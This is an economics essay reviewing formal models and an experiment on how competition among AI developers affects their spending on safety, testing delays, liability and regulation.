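In the top row, an indivisible prize goes to a random lab, and the labs hardly race for it. The 95% in the bottom row is the most the model allows, because it reserves 5% for safety research. These results are for an illustrative scenario, and Gan notes that including service revenue could change how fast the labs go.

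The outcome of Gan's contest depends on the difference between arrival dates, whereas the rule used so far depends on the ratio between scores. Hirshleifer showed that two sides can never both settle on spending nothing under the ratio rule, because if neither spends, the smallest effort by one would win everything. They can under the difference rule if decisiveness multiplied by the value of the prize is low enough. In his example, both sides are content to spend nothing when the prize is 100, but a larger prize at the same decisiveness would give them a reason to spend.

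The size of the prize also matters under the contest rule, because the formula for net marginal cost multiplies V by r. Many descriptions of an AI race assume an enormous prize. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that if all parties placed enormous value on being first to superintelligence, they would probably divert time and resources from safety research. That follows if the prize goes to the most capable or fastest firm, but if customers awarded it for reliability, a larger prize would lead firms to put more resources into the precautions customers noticed.

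AI developers actually compete for both kinds of prize, since they sell today's models while trying to build much stronger ones. Suppose the current market is worth 100 and customers decide it, while a separate future prize depends only on capability. With r = 1 in both contests and one direct cost of 1 per unit, the costs become:

| Value of the capability prize | Net cost, quality-raising | Net cost, capability-slowing |
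|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.25 | 17.25 |

Honesty training stops being profitable once the capability prize is as large as the current market. If the prize is ten times as large, even a 1% loss of capability outweighs the customers the training attracts. Whether a firm considers the training profitable therefore depends on how large its managers expect the prize to be. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests assuming that the leading developers believe "winning the race to AGI is tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with broadly human abilities. A manager who believed this would value the prize at far more than a year of sales.

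The loss d can shrink, however, if the precaution uses resources that would not have gone to capability. Gan's model leaves out customer revenue, so the computing power that serves customers is worth nothing to the labs in it, and Gan points out that a lab free to choose would move that power into safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* quotes Anthropic describing its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", so such a transfer is at least possible.

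In a pure capability race, honesty training that took chips from serving customers would have d = 0, leaving only the direct cost of 1. In a market, the same transfer would annoy customers and lower the score. But even in a pure race, a developer needs revenue to buy the next generation of chips, so it could not keep taking chips from its customers for long. The transfer also would not help with a two-month hold, which takes two months however many chips the developer has.

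### What one month of delay costs

A delay can cost very different amounts in a market and in a race. Suppose a new model would raise a developer's market share by 10 points for 12 months, until its rival releases something equally good. In a market worth 100 a year, that advantage is worth 10. If the developer waits a month and the rival's schedule does not change, the advantage lasts 11 months and the developer loses about 0.83.

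Now suppose the month instead reduces the developer's chance of winning a single prize worth 100 by 10 percentage points. The developer loses 10 on average, twelve times its loss in the market. The market loss ends when the new model goes on sale, but in the race one month can decide who gets the entire prize, and the loser cannot recover later.

A market with a strong first-mover advantage lies between these cases. If a fifth of the customers who would have come during the missing month stay with the rival for the other 11 months, the developer loses another 1.83, which brings its total loss from the delay to about 2.67.

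Losing 10 points from a one-month delay assumes a race in which even a short lead matters enormously. If the delay moves two equal firms from 50/50 to 40/60, each month of lead multiplies a firm's odds by 1.5. A one-year lead would then multiply them by about 130, compared with 2.5 in Gan's baseline. With Gan's figure, finishing one month behind two level rivals lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to about 31.7%. On a prize worth 100, the lab loses about 1.6, roughly twice the loss in the market example.

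Gan's figure shows that a month's delay need not be ruinous when there is a single prize, though it does not measure the real race. A larger prize could make the delay ruinous even at this lower decisiveness. If the prize were worth 1,000, the loss from the same delay would be 16.

As in a divided market, most of what a firm loses by waiting comes from its rival not waiting too. If both firms in the two-firm race waited a month, each would still have an even chance of winning and, at Gan's discount rate, would lose only 0.25% of its expected prize.

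### Does reliability still count inside the firm?

Leaving customers out of the calculation may undervalue reliability, because AI developers also use their own models to write code and run experiments. A model that invents results or hides its mistakes wastes researchers' time, so honesty training could speed up the developer's own work even if no customer noticed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also treats safety work that advances capability as a real possibility, and finds that such work makes it harder to set a fixed rule in advance for dividing computing power.

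The training is worthwhile only if the internal gain is fairly large. With a capability prize of 100 and r = 1, the training would need to raise capability by 5% to cover its direct cost of 1 and the 1% of capability it takes away. At r = 2, it would need to raise capability by 3%. A more decisive race makes an internal improvement more valuable, just as a more decisive market does for an improvement that customers notice.

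Suppose coding takes half of the researchers' time and a more reliable model makes coding 10% faster. Research overall then becomes about 4.8% faster, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Even if capability rose by the same percentage as research speed, the training would fall just short of the 5% threshold at r = 1, though it would pass the 3% threshold at r = 2. If coding took only a quarter of the time, research would speed up by about 2.3% and the training would fall short of both thresholds.

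The result depends on how much tasks other than coding limit progress. Kwa, who studied how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic, considered a case in which those tasks are a strict bottleneck, so that improvements in coding can increase total output only up to a ceiling. Kwa noted that colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, disagreed with the analysis. If better models also helped researchers choose experiments and interpret the results, reliability would be worth more than the coding example suggests.

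The objection therefore holds for some precautions. In a capability race, a developer still has a reason to want a model that follows instructions, admits uncertainty and reports failed experiments truthfully. It would fund these improvements until they stopped helping its researchers.

That incentive does not extend to every kind of safety that customers or the public might want. A filter that stops outside users from getting help with a weapon does not make the developer's own experiments run faster. Two months of testing before release may reveal a serious danger, but it speeds up the developer's research only if it also exposes a fault that was slowing that research.

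*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* similarly argues that safety investment is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should produce a good deal of investment in preventing many types of accident. It also argues that the leading developers neglect forward-looking research into catastrophic risks. A developer racing for capability could have good reason to fix the errors its own staff meet every day but very little reason to look for a failure that might happen once.

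## What do models predict when safety only slows a firm down?

Several well-known models of AI competition resemble the pure capability race above, in that safety causes a firm the loss d and attracts no customers. Firms in these models still choose some safety, because a disaster would destroy what they are competing for. How much they choose depends on who bears the harm from a disaster, how close the rivals are and what each expects the other to do.

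### Safety as a deduction from the score

Armstrong and colleagues circulated their model in 2013 and published a journal version in 2016. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. It then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

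A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut gains the team ε × s × e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it wins it now faces an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

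s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. If there are two teams, with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, safety is 0.75 and the risk of disaster is 25%.

Teams that know more take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a narrow lead therefore takes few precautions, because any more would let the second team overtake it. The formulas give these risks of disaster for μ = 1.5:

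| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Because a team's score is c − s, each unit of safety, of whatever kind, lowers the score by one unit. If the maximum capability μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that a small reduction in score seldom changes who wins, so they can be careful. If μ is close to zero, they take no precautions.

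Sharing the prize also makes teams more careful, because losing hurts them less. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a commitment by every firm to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins. If firms pledge half and consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity effectively falls from 1 to 0.625, and the risk for two teams with public capabilities falls from 52% to about 36%. The pledge doesn't change how much safety lowers a team's score.

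### Safety and performance from one budget

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, capability is a matter of luck. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let each firm buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × X_pᵝ

safety: s = A × X_sᵅ × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing power the firm puts into performance and safety, and A and B measure how productive it is at each. The exponents α and β set how strongly the results respond to more computing power. With β = 0.5, for example, four times the computing power doubles performance. The parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ = 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the firm also puts more into safety.

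Safety (s) here is the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so a firm with s = 3 has a 75% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, a disaster caused by any firm hits all of them. Two firms with s = 3 therefore have a 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, chance of avoiding one.

A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, which is the contest rule with r = 1. The winner gets a prize of 1 if there is no disaster. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each firm suffers a further loss. Firms also pay for their computing power.

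Jensen and colleagues show that when the firms are identical, a higher price of computing power makes everyone safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose that cheaper chips lead both firms to use four times as much computing power for each purpose. Safety is then multiplied by 4 to the power α − θβ. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold for θ is 1, and two firms that start with s = 3 end up here:

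| θ | Each firm's safety odds after the expansion | Chance that neither causes a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 8.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 36% |

In this model, cheap computing power is dangerous only if safety becomes harder fast enough as systems improve. Subsidies can also raise or lower safety. A large enough subsidy to a single firm makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small, because its rivals can no longer keep up and it can concentrate on safety. But a subsidy to a firm only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitors often reduces safety.

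Jensen and colleagues add that θ may be low or even negative in markets where only safe systems do well, such as self-driving cars. In the model, a negative θ means that better systems are easier to make safe, which gives a firm one more reason to spend on performance. It does not mean that buyers prefer the safer system, because a firm's chance of winning depends only on performance. If a firm with an equal rival moves 1% of its performance computing to safety, its performance falls by 0.5% at β = 0.5 and its chance of winning falls by about 0.125 percentage points, whatever the value of θ.

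Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also have firms divide limited resources, in this case between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI because it uses resources that could have gone to speed. In the model, when more firms share the industry's fixed resources, more of those resources go to speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

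The model also has a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows how that can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of earning its developer 100 and a 50% chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 150. A firm that builds AGI first expects to lose 25. If its rival builds it first, the firm expects to lose 75, because it bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of the profit. Each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let its rival do so.

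In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the risk of doom on one side of the critical market size and lower it on the other. As with the price of computing power, a policy that limits resources could therefore make AI safer in one market and more dangerous in another, even though safety slows the firm in both.

Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that the race stops only if firms bear the cost of ruin themselves, and calculates the private liability needed to make waiting worthwhile again. In the invented example, the developer that caused the disaster would have to pay more than 100 on top of its own loss of 150 before it would expect to lose more by winning than by letting its rival win. A liability of that size would be hard to collect from a company the disaster had already ruined.

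### Delay without a single prize

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds a similar pressure to hurry when two firms divide a market over two periods. Each firm can release its AI model in the first period, or test it then and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe model earns a profit. An unsafe one causes an accident for which the firm is liable, and the firm then withdraws it.

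If both firms release at the same time and sell in the same period, they split the market equally. If one releases early and its model proves safe, it keeps a share k of more than half after the other firm enters the market. The difference between k and one half is the first-mover advantage.

Suppose that the whole market is worth 100 per period and that the liability for an accident is also 100. The two models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, and the chance that they are unsafe is 55%. Testing always reveals the truth. An early release then loses 10 on average in the first period (a 45% chance of earning 100 against a 55% chance of paying 100), so the firms would earn most in total if both waited. Choi and colleagues' formulas give these expected profits for firms A and B:

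| Share the first mover keeps | Neither releases early (A / B) | Only A releases early (A / B) | Both release early (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 22.5 / 22.5 | 14.75 / 20.25 | 17.5 / 17.5 |
| 65% | 22.5 / 22.5 | 19.25 / 15.75 | 17.5 / 17.5 |
| 75% | 22.5 / 22.5 | 23.75 / 11.25 | 17.5 / 17.5 |

With a first-mover share of 55%, each firm does better by waiting, whatever its rival does. At 75%, each does better by releasing early, and each gets a payoff of 17.5 instead of the 22.5 it would get if both waited. At 65%, a firm wants to wait if its rival waits and to release early if its rival does. Choi and colleagues attribute early release in this middle case to a "fear of missing out".

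At 75%, the late firm still gets a quarter of the market if the models are safe, so the race is far from winner-take-all. But the firm loses 6.25 by waiting while its rival releases.

Competition can also make firms too slow. Suppose now that the first mover keeps only 55% of the market, that the models have a 60% chance of being unsafe, and that testing catches three quarters of unsafe models. A release by either firm would reveal for certain whether both models are safe. Each firm would earn 10 if both released early and about 6.9 if both waited. But a firm that released alone would earn only 2, while its rival waited to see the result and earned 18. Each firm therefore prefers to let the other release first, so neither releases early.

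If the risk is high enough, competition causes no distortion, because neither firm releases early whether they compete or cooperate. With liability equal to profit and both periods equally important, this happens when the chance that a model is unsafe exceeds about 73%.

Choi and colleagues measure these distortions against the firms' joint profit. When an accident would do great harm to outsiders, waiting is usually best for society, so hesitation that costs the firms money may benefit everyone else.

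Safety testing slows a firm down here because it takes a period, during which the rival can take customers. The firm uses the tests to decide whether to release, but they do not make the product more attractive. Choi and colleagues point out that the first mover's larger share can partly be a premium for a safe product, since an early entrant stays in the market only if its model has proved safe. But a firm earns that premium by releasing early, so customers' trust gives firms more reason to rush.

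Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, go further and remove the finish line. Writing after several AI executives called for slower development, they ask when two profit-maximising firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Both firms earn profits continuously, and each can change its development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a racing firm's. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

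Let a be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Let h be the effective hazard, a constant rate of disaster that summarises how dangerous racing is. There are then three possible outcomes:

| Effective hazard h | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Race; lasting restraint is impossible |
| Between the two thresholds | Either race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
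| Above (1 − g)a | Keep pace with safety; permanent racing is not stable |

These outcomes apply to firms that start level with each other and with safety knowledge. If both firms are already far ahead of safety knowledge, they may race even when the hazard is high, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, so the thresholds are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Each firm earns a total of 0.40 per unit of its current profit rate if both keep pace with safety, and about 0.345 if both race. Both prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about alone. A firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then has to race anyway, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

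That firm loses growth by delaying, though there is no prize to lose. It would still choose to delay if its rival would also slow down. More danger makes this choice more likely, because a disaster would end the firm's own profits too. Faster safety research has a similar effect, because firms then give up less growth by keeping pace with safety. If g rises to 0.75 and the hazard stays at 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and only restraint remains.

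Restraint also depends on seeing what the rival is doing. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can hide a new model until they deploy it. A firm that secretly breaks its restraint builds a lead before its rival can respond. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, their formula implies that restraint can be sustained only if the hidden period is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. In that time, a racing firm's progress would multiply its profit by about 3.4 if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that letting an outside evaluator such as METR report on internal models would make restraint easier to sustain.

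Fudenberg and Koh's result seems to contradict that of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that public information increases risk. The results differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once and cannot react to each other. A leader with a close rival learns only how little safety it can keep without being overtaken. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same.

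Gan finds an even stronger effect when labs publish the research itself. If every lab released its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all three would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. In Gan's illustrative scenario, that would stretch the period of fastest progress from 18 months to 69. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, so their releases would slow the race by less.

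### How people play the race

These models assume that firms calculate their best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* instead shows how people behave. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each participant played a company competing against one other participant.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5. An unsafe move immediately earned 2.4 points against a safe move and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The game had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end received 100 points, or the two split them if they tied.

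A winner who had played unsafe could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk was the fraction of their moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the same game. They point out that the loser never faces this risk. The loser keeps the points from each round, however many unsafe moves they made.

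These rules make a single unsafe move very attractive. If both players choose safe for nine rounds, they tie and each gets 59 points. If one of them plays unsafe once, that player finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the group with the highest risk, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and the player who makes it averages about 99 points.

Participants often chose unsafe moves in all three groups. The researchers had predicted that a maximum risk of 90% would lead to more safe choices than one of 60%, but they found practically no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. Unsafe moves were somewhat more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

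The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's behaviour. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high when the rival's last move was unsafe, after accounting for race position and the player's own last move. This fits Fudenberg and Koh's idea that restraint depends on what the rival does, but the researchers caution that it does not prove one move caused the next.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in the fullest analysis. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves. In simpler analyses that did not let the effect depend on recent moves, being ahead was instead weakly associated with more unsafe choices. The researchers also looked for this pattern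 only after their original predictions had failed. Falling behind may well push people towards risk, but this experiment provides much stronger evidence that they copy a rival's unsafe behaviour.

Evidence from AI players cannot yet replace more evidence from people. Pham and colleagues found that AI models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could respond quite differently to opponents and to their position in the race. Some models recalled the rules well but lost track of the state of the game. Relabeling the two moves could also change a model's choices, even though the game was the same.

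### If some of the safety won customers

None of these studies assumes that a safer product attracts buyers, but small changes to their models show what would happen if it did. If customers' approval restored half of the score a team gives up for safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model, cutting safety would gain a team only half as much, and the level of safety in the formula would double. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, e = 1, and μ = 1.5, safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.6, and the risk of disaster would fall from 70% to 40%. If approval restored all of the lost score, every team would choose complete safety, because cutting it would no longer help anyone win.

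The same change to Jensen and colleagues' model makes a firm's chance of winning depend partly on its safety. Suppose that customers value a 1% improvement in safety as much as a 0.25% improvement in performance, and that α = β = 0.5 and θ = 0. A firm that did not care about disasters would still put 20% of its computing power into safety to win customers. It would lose market share if it put in either less or more.

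In Choi and colleagues' model, the first mover would keep a smaller share if customers preferred a tested product. In the example with perfect tests, early release would no longer be inevitable if that share fell from 75% to 65%, and both firms would wait if it fell to 55%. This effect depends on customers valuing the testing itself. Customers who trusted only a product with a record of safe use would favour the firm that released first.

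In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms would restrain themselves more readily if distrustful customers paid less for extra capability. If this lowered a from 2 to 1.4 in their example with a constant hazard of 0.9, the thresholds would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.7, so racing would no longer be stable.

In the experiment's game, the furthest player takes the whole prize, so a small commercial advantage for safety would be enough to reverse the incentive. If customers' approval moved a safe player forward 1.6 steps instead of 1, a player who made a single unsafe move against an always-safe opponent would lose the prize instead of winning it.

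All of these changes treat safety as one thing, although a real developer can choose each precaution separately. Suppose that in Armstrong and colleagues' model a team must prevent both everyday errors and a rare catastrophe to succeed, but customers reward only preventing the errors. Every team would then eliminate the errors, so none would gain an advantage over the others, and they would all cut their protection against catastrophe as before. With five teams, this protection would stay at 0.3 and the risk of disaster at 70%.

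A fixed budget could make the result worse. In a model like Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues', a firm would then have to take the resources for preventing errors from other work. It would be reluctant to take them all from speed, which helps it win, so it could take some from work on catastrophic risk, which doesn't. Customers would then get a more reliable product from a developer that was less careful about catastrophic risk.

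## What do models predict when customers pay for safety?

Two models assume that safety raises revenue. In Tsoy's model, businesses that put an AI into their products pay its provider more if the AI causes them fewer accidents. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), revenue from the finished product rises with both its performance and its safety. Both models predict some safety spending without any regulation, but they differ on whether a mild safety rule can make products less safe.

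### One provider and several competing firms

In Tsoy's example, a group of travel agencies use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot lowers their costs, but if it gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. All the agencies get the underlying model from one provider, which bears none of these losses.

The model has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
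2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy all of it.

Safety training here means collecting examples and training the model on them. Accidents raise the cost of every sale, and Tsoy assumes that this cost falls as a power of the amount of safety data:

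cost per sale = a + b / k^β

Here k is the total useful safety data behind a firm's product, from both the provider and the firm. The constant a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, and b is the extra cost that training can reduce. The exponent β sets how fast the extra cost falls as k grows. Halving that extra cost takes twice as much data if β = 1 and four times as much if β = 0.5.

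Let λ be the price of one safety example, and let A be the profit a firm loses if its cost per sale rises by 1. One more example then adds A × βb / k^(β+1) to the firm's profit. The firm keeps adding examples until this gain equals λ, which gives:

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

If the provider has already supplied part of k, the firm adds only the rest.

Suppose β = 1, A × b = 10,000 and λ = 1. Each firm then wants k = 100, because the hundredth example costs 1 and saves the firm about 1 in accident costs.

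In this model, an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it charges less, sells more and takes business from its rivals, even though travellers do not compare the agencies' safety records. The training therefore works much like a precaution that raises quality, except that it wins customers through a lower price.

### Why rivalry raises safety spending

When one agency's costs fall and it sells more trips, the price its rivals can charge for similar trips falls. The agency considers only its own gain, not its rivals' loss.

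The size of the loss depends on γ, which measures how similar the firms' products are. It runs from 0, where the products do not compete, towards 1, where customers hardly care which one they buy. With two firms, Tsoy's formulas imply that the rival loses γ/2 times the first firm's gain from lower costs. If γ = 0.5 and an example is worth 1 to the firm that pays for it, the rival loses 0.25, so the example is worth 0.75 to the two firms together.

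The firms' joint profit is then highest when each trains on √7,500, or about 87, safety examples. Each firm instead uses 100, about 15% more. With γ = 0.9, the rival's loss equals 45% of the first firm's gain, and the excess rises to about 35%.

The excess training hurts the firms only slightly. At γ = 0.5, each firm trains on 100 examples, and each would be about 1.8 better off if both stopped at 87. Neither stops there because a firm that did so alone would lose about 2.1.

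Tsoy also compares the firms' choice with the level that maximises market welfare, the paper's term for everyone's profits plus the benefit consumers get from the products they buy. By this standard, two competing firms never do too much. At γ = 0.5 they do about 13% too little, because consumers gain from lower prices and the firms do not count that gain.

Market welfare leaves out the injuries and losses that accidents cause to consumers directly. Including them usually justifies more safety training if training can prevent most of the harm. But safety training also makes the product cheaper, so people use it more. If most of the harm comes from accidents that no amount of training would prevent, the extra use can cause more harm than the training prevents.

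### When more competition makes each product less safe

Competition also shrinks profits. A firm with many close rivals sells less and earns less on each sale, so it loses less when its costs rise. In the formula, k falls along with A.

The table compares four markets that differ only in the number of firms and the similarity of their products, with β = 1 in each. The last column shows the safety training behind each product, scaled so that the first market equals 100.

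| Number of firms | Similarity γ | Compared with joint-profit level | Compared with market-welfare level | Safety training per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | +15% | −13% | 100 |
| 2 | 0.9 | +35% | −3% | 101 |
| 5 | 0.5 | +53% | −3% | 83 |
| 5 | 0.9 | +107% | +14% | 80 |

When the number of firms rises from two to five at γ = 0.5, each product gets 17% less safety training. The joint-profit level falls even faster, so the firms' excess over it grows from 15% to 53%. "Over-investment" in this model therefore does not mean that competition has made any product safer.

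The effect of product similarity (γ) is less regular. With two firms, safety training falls by about 8% as γ rises from 0 to 0.5, reaches its lowest point at about 0.67 and then rises slightly. When products are very similar, a small cost advantage wins enough sales to offset some of the lost profit.

These results are more mixed than those from the earlier contest formula, in which firms divided a market of fixed value. In that formula, a more decisive contest always made a reliability improvement more valuable to two equal firms. In Tsoy's model, the contest becomes more decisive as products become more similar, but the prize also shrinks.

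### Why the provider may do too little

A single safety example from the provider improves the model for every firm that uses it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) points out that a flaw in one model update can likewise spread to many products built on it. The provider therefore seems well placed to do safety work, but it gets only part of the benefit.

Suppose again that two agencies each want k = 100 and pay 1 for each example of their own. The provider can produce examples for 0.02 each, but they are less relevant to travel bookings. Tsoy counts n of them as n^ρ of an agency's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. With ρ = 0.5, 2,500 of the provider's examples count as 50 of the agency's.

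Rivalry leads each agency to bring its total up to 100, even though a lower total would increase their joint profit. The three companies' combined cost of reaching 100 is lowest when the provider makes 2,500 examples, at a cost of 50, and each agency adds 50 more. If the agencies pay a flat subscription and bargaining gives the provider half of what they gain, it makes only 625 examples, at a cost of 12.5. These contribute 25 to each agency's total, so each has to add 75. The provider stops at 625 because the other 1,875 examples would cost it 37.5 and raise its fees by only 25, half of the 50 they would save the agencies altogether.

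As a group, the agencies would be willing to pay for the extra work, but each bargains separately, and only after the provider has decided how much to do.

Charging by use makes the problem slightly worse. A fee on every token (a chunk of text that a language model reads or writes) raises the agency's cost per sale, which makes it less competitive with its rival. With two agencies and γ = 0.5, every unit of money the provider collects through the fee costs an agency about 1.07 units. The provider can therefore charge less for its safety work, and it makes about 550 examples instead of 625.

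In this example, the provider's shortfall makes safety more expensive but doesn't make the final product less safe, because the agencies bring the total back to 100. The provider's effort affects the final level of safety only when the provider does so much that the agencies add nothing.

The result depends on whether the agencies can replace the provider's work. A travel agency can easily collect examples of wrong answers about refunds, but it could hardly find and remove a hidden tendency in the model to deceive its users. It may also lack the access needed to retrain the model.

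Making the provider liable for accidents may be a remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that a party that bears none of the losses from accidents will underinvest in preventing them, and that product-liability law is hard to apply to model providers. In Europe, the revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability (liability without proof of fault) to makers of defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

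Yet in an extension of Tsoy's model, where each firm and the provider negotiate the firm's safety training along with the fee, moving part of the existing liability from the firms to the provider changes only the fee. The provider charges more to cover its new losses, the firms have fewer losses of their own, and safety stays the same. Real contracts may be much less complete, and they do nothing for injured people who are not parties to them.

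New liability, as opposed to liability moved from one company to another, makes each accident more expensive, which encourages safety training. But it also lowers the profit on each sale, so the companies sell less and have less to gain from training. The first effect is larger if training can prevent most of the accidents.

### Rival providers

In Tsoy's main model, a single developer sells AI to firms that compete with each other. An extension adds other providers, which lowers fees but doesn't change anyone's safety training. A firm that can switch providers can bargain for a lower fee, but an additional safety example is worth as much to it as before.

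This extension leaves out the main reason competing developers might spend on reliability, which is to win customers. Its simplest version assigns providers to firms at random. If firms instead chose the provider with the safer model, a provider could win additional customers by doing more safety training, and would presumably do more than Tsoy's formula predicts. But firms would have to know which model was safer, which many buyers cannot judge.

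Firms that use a free, openly published model do their own safety training up to the same safety level, k. The final product is less safe only in markets where a commercial provider would have exceeded that level.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

Laufer and colleagues model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. A regulator may first set a minimum level of safety for the finished product, for the developer's system, or for both. The two companies then agree on how to split the revenue, the developer does its safety work, and the specialist adds more. Either company can back out if it expects to lose money.

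In the simplest version, revenue depends only on the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

With an equal split and no regulation, each company adds 0.25, giving the product a safety level of 0.5. A standard of 0.4 is below that level, but it changes what happens if the developer does no safety work. Without the standard, the specialist would still add only 0.25, the product would be less safe, and the developer's revenue would fall. Under the standard, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.4 alone, so the developer can stop its own safety work and still share the revenue from a fairly safe product.

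These are the outcomes under different standards, calculated from the paper's formulas with an equal split:

| Standard | Safety added by developer | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 on specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 on specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
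| 0.49 on specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 on specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 on developer, 1 on specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by leaving the work to the specialist. Above 0.5, the standard makes the product safer than the companies would have chosen, but the developer still does far less safety work than before, and the specialist makes no profit.

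In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the standard is 0.49 and the companies can renegotiate the split. The developer ends up with about 88% of the revenue, and safety again falls from 0.5 to 0.49. The researchers prove that whenever both companies get part of the revenue, some weak standard on the specialist will backfire, provided that costs rise with the square of effort and safety is the only thing the companies choose.

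A rule on both companies avoids this, as the last row shows. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Each benefits from the other's safety work, but without a binding rule, neither can rely on the other's promise to do more. The specialist moves last and would be better off cutting its contribution once the developer had finished.

### When safety and performance affect each other's cost

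The fuller version of Laufer and colleagues' model adds performance, which also brings in revenue. Suppose a company adds an amount p of performance and s of safety. With the simplest numbers, its cost is:

cost = p² + s² + 2xps

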